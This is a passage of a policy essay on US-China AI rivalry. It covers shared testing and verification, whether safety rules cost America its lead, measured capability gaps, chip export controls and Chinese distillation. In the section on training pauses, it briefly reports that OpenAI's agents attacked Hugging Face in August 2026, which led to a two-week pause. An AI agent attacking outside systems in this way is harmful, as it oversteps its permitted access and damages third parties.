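| Verification | It mostly confirms claims that a country has already made | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared procedures and standards | They mostly write down what both sides know | Governments bend standards to favour their own companies |
| Shared software and computers | Many testing tools reveal no secrets | The same tools can help to build stronger models |
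| Tests of models | Testing doesn't directly improve a model | Methods that draw out a model's full ability can also improve it |

They think verification and shared procedures are easier for rivals to cooperate on than the other two, though they don't think rivals should avoid those altogether. One shared procedure they suggest is agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. This would reveal almost nothing secret, and the new incident channel needs such a definition.

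Their concern about tests is well founded. Researchers found that models answered many questions much better when told to "think step by step". The phrase helps testers find out the worst a model can do, but some developers now build it into their products. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects therefore falls into one of the harder categories.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how to run a test but not its contents. To find out whether a model helps people make a dangerous substance, for example, scientists might give the model to volunteers with different levels of training and watch them work in a secure laboratory. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to keep the laboratory safe and which harmless substances to use instead of dangerous ones. They would not share the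 tricks that get a model to help or the biological knowledge that would make its help dangerous. On safeguards, Knight and Singer would have the experts discuss filters and other controls outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

For borderline cases, Sheehan proposes that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, America should want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle still settles the easy cases. It supports sharing a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens, but not a method for getting the best possible answers on virology, even if its inventor meant it for testing.

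Even when secrecy is no obstacle, developers may not use the safety research that others share. American researchers have already published a great deal about safety, and DeepSeek still left common safeguards out of V4, so a lack of knowledge may not have been the main problem. Knight and Singer respond by citing He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After scientists around the world protested, China punished him and tightened its rules, at least on paper. His case suggests that outside pressure and shared standards can change Chinese policy, though in that case the pressure followed a scandal.

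Joint work on verification would be a good place to start, because it is less risky than most other joint research and any later limit on AI would depend on it. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control. American and Chinese engineers could likewise install the same monitoring devices in one small data centre in each country, then spend a few months trying to fool them. Even if the engineers succeeded, negotiators would learn which promises they couldn't yet check.

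## Whether regulating American AI gives China the lead

Inspections and chip counts matter only if both countries accept a limit, but many opponents of regulation worry that America will slow itself down with its own laws while China carries on. Whether they are right depends on how far ahead American companies are and how much of that lead a given rule would use up.

### From Senate hearings to the fight over state laws

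Technology companies were making this argument before ChatGPT. In 2018, Transformer recounts, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. By 2023 the argument had become a standard reply to proposals for AI regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself.

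In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

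The argument had more effect in Washington after Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and David Sacks said the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same to its own. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The Senate removed the ban from the bill. In September Senator Ted Cruz was still arguing that beating China should come before regulation, according to *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, 2025).

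Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold money from states that enforced them (Barry, 2026, *Trump’s AI executive order is about ‘wokeness,’ not national security*). Sacks argued that companies would struggle to build new models under differing state rules.

The clearest case of the argument changing a policy came in May 2026. Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary programme in which the government would test powerful models 90 days before their release. He cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to start, telling reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the version he signed two weeks later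 cut the period to 30 days.

### Who benefits from the argument

OpenAI's 2025 comments on Trump's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". Hashim is an editor at Transformer and worked on the research behind its article, so these two accounts aren't independent.

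AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how companies and their allies now use the argument to seek investment, subsidies and export controls as well as deregulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the race for global dominance largely "a fiction". He thinks almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger forms of the idea, and that the real race to build human-level AI is mostly between American companies.

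Transformer concedes that many people who make the argument are nonetheless sincere. Biden's officials privately told Axios reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. These officials had no AI models to sell, and they supported some regulation.

Motives are also hard to judge because companies use the same fear to defend opposite policies. Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that controls on the most advanced chips should stay but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Each position suited the speaker's company. Transformer's own main funder has close links with Anthropic.

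One rough test of whether people sincerely oppose safety rules to protect America's lead is whether they also oppose selling chips to China. Barry thinks Trump fails this test. Sacks defends the sales by arguing that America is better off if Chinese AI depends on American chips than if China learns to make its own. His position is coherent, but it accepts that some of the lead is worth risking for another goal, and supporters of safety rules say the same about safety.

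### How many months the lead is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of ability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) provides another measurement, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

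| Test | Models behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, a long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, a long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| A general index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
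| Furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months |

Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Epoch's list of scores allows a more direct comparison. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the gap could reasonably be anywhere from about five to eight months.

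The gap in months also depends on how it is measured. The usual method is to take a new Chinese model and find how long ago an American one first did as well. By that method GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months.

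Developers may also tune their models to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

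The lead is therefore probably between four and eight months, and somewhat longer on difficult tasks that take many steps. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is at the high end but not unreasonable. The gap in hacking seems to have narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack on Chrome's software, which suggests that catching up to those two models could take a while. All these measurements date from July or earlier, so they don't cover the American models released in the autumn.

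### Chips, money and talent

American companies are ahead mainly because they have more computing power. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four plans to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

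China makes up for some of its shortage of computing power with talent and efficiency. Sheehan notes that it produces more top AI researchers than any other country. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 86 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and scored slightly higher than Grok 4. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot got similar results with far less computing.

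Washington has tried to preserve America's lead in computing power by restricting chip sales. Until recently, these restrictions had a large gap. Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, if the data centre later rents them to Chinese customers. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going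 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Operators already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, and officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 750 of them could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about three months, but would need nearly three years to do as much computing as Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-5. The rule should make it much harder to rent enough computing for the largest models, though a Chinese company could still do a lot of computing below the limit.

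The restriction may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that export law didn't cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress to change the law.

China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence. In November, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, Reuters reported. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now to gain independence later, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed the next year would decide everything.

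### What a safety rule delays

Opponents of regulation often speak as if every rule slowed research, but most of the rules under discussion don't touch it.

| Kind of rule | What has to wait | Delay to research |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Nothing | None, apart from staff time |
| Outside audits | Usually nothing | Small, if auditors work alongside developers |
| Testing before release | Sale of the finished model | Small, since work on the next model can continue |
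| A pause in training | The next model | As long as the pause lasts |

The main American laws on frontier AI belong in the first row. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

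Suppose a company needs 40 people to do this work, at $500,000 each per year (both numbers are invented). The team would cost $20 million a year, or about $1 for every $8,000 that an average member of the group in the Brookings comparison plans to invest in 2026. California's main duties begin when a company's revenue exceeds $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the same team would cost about 4% of revenue, though a smaller developer would presumably need a smaller team.

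Sacks's point about a patchwork is stronger as a worry about the future. If one state required a model to do something another prohibited, developers might have to build two versions or withdraw from one market. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment replies that states have passed fewer AI laws than people suggest, and that most of them govern how people use AI in fields that states already regulate. Illinois, for example, has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. A single national standard would prevent conflicts between states, but Trump's December order attacked the state laws without setting one.

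Testing before release costs more, but it mainly delays sales, because developers can train their next model while government experts spend 30 days examining the finished one. The company loses a month's revenue from the new model, some of which would have paid for chips, but a Chinese company also has to wait a month before it can start copying the model's answers.

A pause in training does delay research. On 18 August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Two weeks is about 12% of a four-month lead, or 7% of a seven-month lead. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, so the total delay to some of its work was probably longer. Even after choosing to pause part of its most important work, OpenAI remained ahead of every Chinese developer, so a law would have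 to delay research much more than this to end the American lead.

### A year at half speed

A longer slowdown, however, could eliminate the lead. Suppose America leads by six months and slows to half its normal pace for a year, while China doesn't slow down. The six-month lead is within the measured range, but the other numbers are invented. Measured in months of normal work, America's progress starts at 6 and rises by 6 to 12. If Chinese developers work independently, their progress starts at 0 and rises by 12, so they catch up by the end of the year.

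Now suppose that half of China's progress comes from American work, through distillation, published research or the example of finished products. That half slows when America does. Chinese developers advance 6 months through their own efforts but only 3 through American work, so they end the year at 9, with America still 3 months ahead.

In general, if America works at a fraction *r* of its normal pace for *T* months, and a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on America, the gap closes by

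*T*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) months.

| What America does alone | Lead left if China is independent | Lead left if half of China's progress depends on America |
|---|---|---|
| Halts training for two weeks | 5½ months | 5¾ months |
| Works at half pace for a year | None | 3 months |
| Halts training for a year | China leads by 6 months | None |

The second column of results is probably too optimistic in the short run. A Chinese developer six months behind could keep learning from existing American models for some time after America slowed down. The slowdown would affect it only when little was left to copy. China's dependence on American work therefore does more to keep it from overtaking America than from catching up.

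### How much China copies

In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless. It said many AI companies use distillation, and it accused America of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Los Angeles Times.

The ministry's defence isn't quite consistent, because it denies the accusation and then says the practice is normal. Distillation is common, and developers routinely train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones. But the American complaint is about training on the outputs of another company's model without permission, and the ministry doesn't address that by calling distillation normal.

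Kimi K3's performance hints that copying American models contributes to Chinese models' abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so much worse on the hardest hacking tests. A company can copy only the answers that customers can get from an American model, and American developers block many requests for help with cyberattacks. Copying is therefore a plausible reason for a Chinese model to be strong where American models answer freely and weak where they refuse. Another is that Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, had less computing power to devote to a difficult skill.

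Chinese companies almost certainly do more than copy. Distillation needs a capable model to start with, and copying American models' answers doesn't show a company how to train one with so few chips. Chinese laboratories have also published methods of their own that developers elsewhere now use. The American agencies probably have good evidence of unauthorised distillation, but their advisory doesn't show how much of China's progress it explains. Nobody has measured that share, though it is probably well above zero and well below 100%. Outsiders could learn more by watching how quickly Chinese companies match unreleased American models, whose answers they can't copy.

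If copying is important, better protection against it would do more for the American lead than avoiding safety rules. Some safety rules would even slow China down, such as a law requiring companies to guard their models against theft or check who is sending them millions of questions.

### Four years of Chinese rules

China began regulating AI seriously in 2021 and requires far more of its companies than any American law does. If regulation made countries fall behind in AI, China should have fallen further behind the United States since then.

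Regulation did seem to hold China back at first. After its rules on generative AI took effect in 2023, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses of AI. Chinese models were already well behind American ones, and Sheehan recalls that the gap looked likely to grow. Instead it shrank, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's models alarmed investors so much that American technology shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

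Sheehan doesn't claim that the rules helped. He thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter much more than regulation. He also credits China's approach to regulation, in which officials issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often, and have learned about the technology by meeting companies regularly. In a later essay he says more cautiously that the rules "didn't dramatically slow down innovation".

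The evidence does not support a much stronger claim than that. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without the rules. Catching up is also easier than leading, because the follower can see what works, so regulation might slow the leader more. And most of the Chinese rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, so its researchers could keep working while it waited for approval. China's experience is good evidence that a country can impose strict conditions on the release of AI without ruining its industry. But Beijing has never ordered a pause in training, so China's experience does not show what effect one would have.

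The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, has a different reason for expecting AI regulation, particularly the kind Beijing proposes, to hurt the United States disproportionately. It says China has a long history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, whereas other countries enforce such agreements as law. This is a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can check, but it has little to do with a law like California's, which binds American companies whatever China does and costs them little.

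Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues instead that good rules help companies by reducing uncertainty. He may be right, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness, which is better evidence that moderate rules do little harm than that they help.

He also argues that a lead has little value if rivals can close it within months. A supporter of the race could find the same fact alarming, because a country only a few months ahead could lose its lead after a few mistakes. The value of a short lead depends on how a country uses it. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. A few weeks of testing fits that purpose well.

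### When the worry is justified

The fear of losing the lead is reasonable if America slows down sharply, alone and for a long time. A complete halt for a year would last longer than every recent estimate of the lead. A year at half speed would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers don't depend on American work. Two years at half speed, the length of time Amodei considers helpful, would use it up even if half of Chinese progress depended on American work.

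The danger could be greater than the table suggests if AI is speeding up AI research. A country that reached that stage first would pull away from the other, and six months might matter much more in 2028 than in 2024. Export controls may reduce the danger by leaving China too short of chips to keep up its normal pace, which would give America more time, though the effect of the November rule won't be visible for months.

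Laws can also outlast the reasons for them. Congress might pass a one-year slowdown and renew it out of habit, or because no politician wanted to be blamed for ending it if an accident followed. Once the slowdown ended, an American company that had spent a year at half speed would need time to rebuild its teams and restart its largest projects.

A government could guard against much of this by tying a slowdown to the measured gap. Outside testers can already estimate the gap fairly quickly; AISI published its results for GLM-5.2 within weeks of the model's release. At half speed, America would lose at most half a month of its lead each month, so a law that ended the slowdown when the gap fell to three months would leave some margin for error. The tests would miss any powerful model that a Chinese company kept secret, so American intelligence agencies would also have to watch for large training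 runs.
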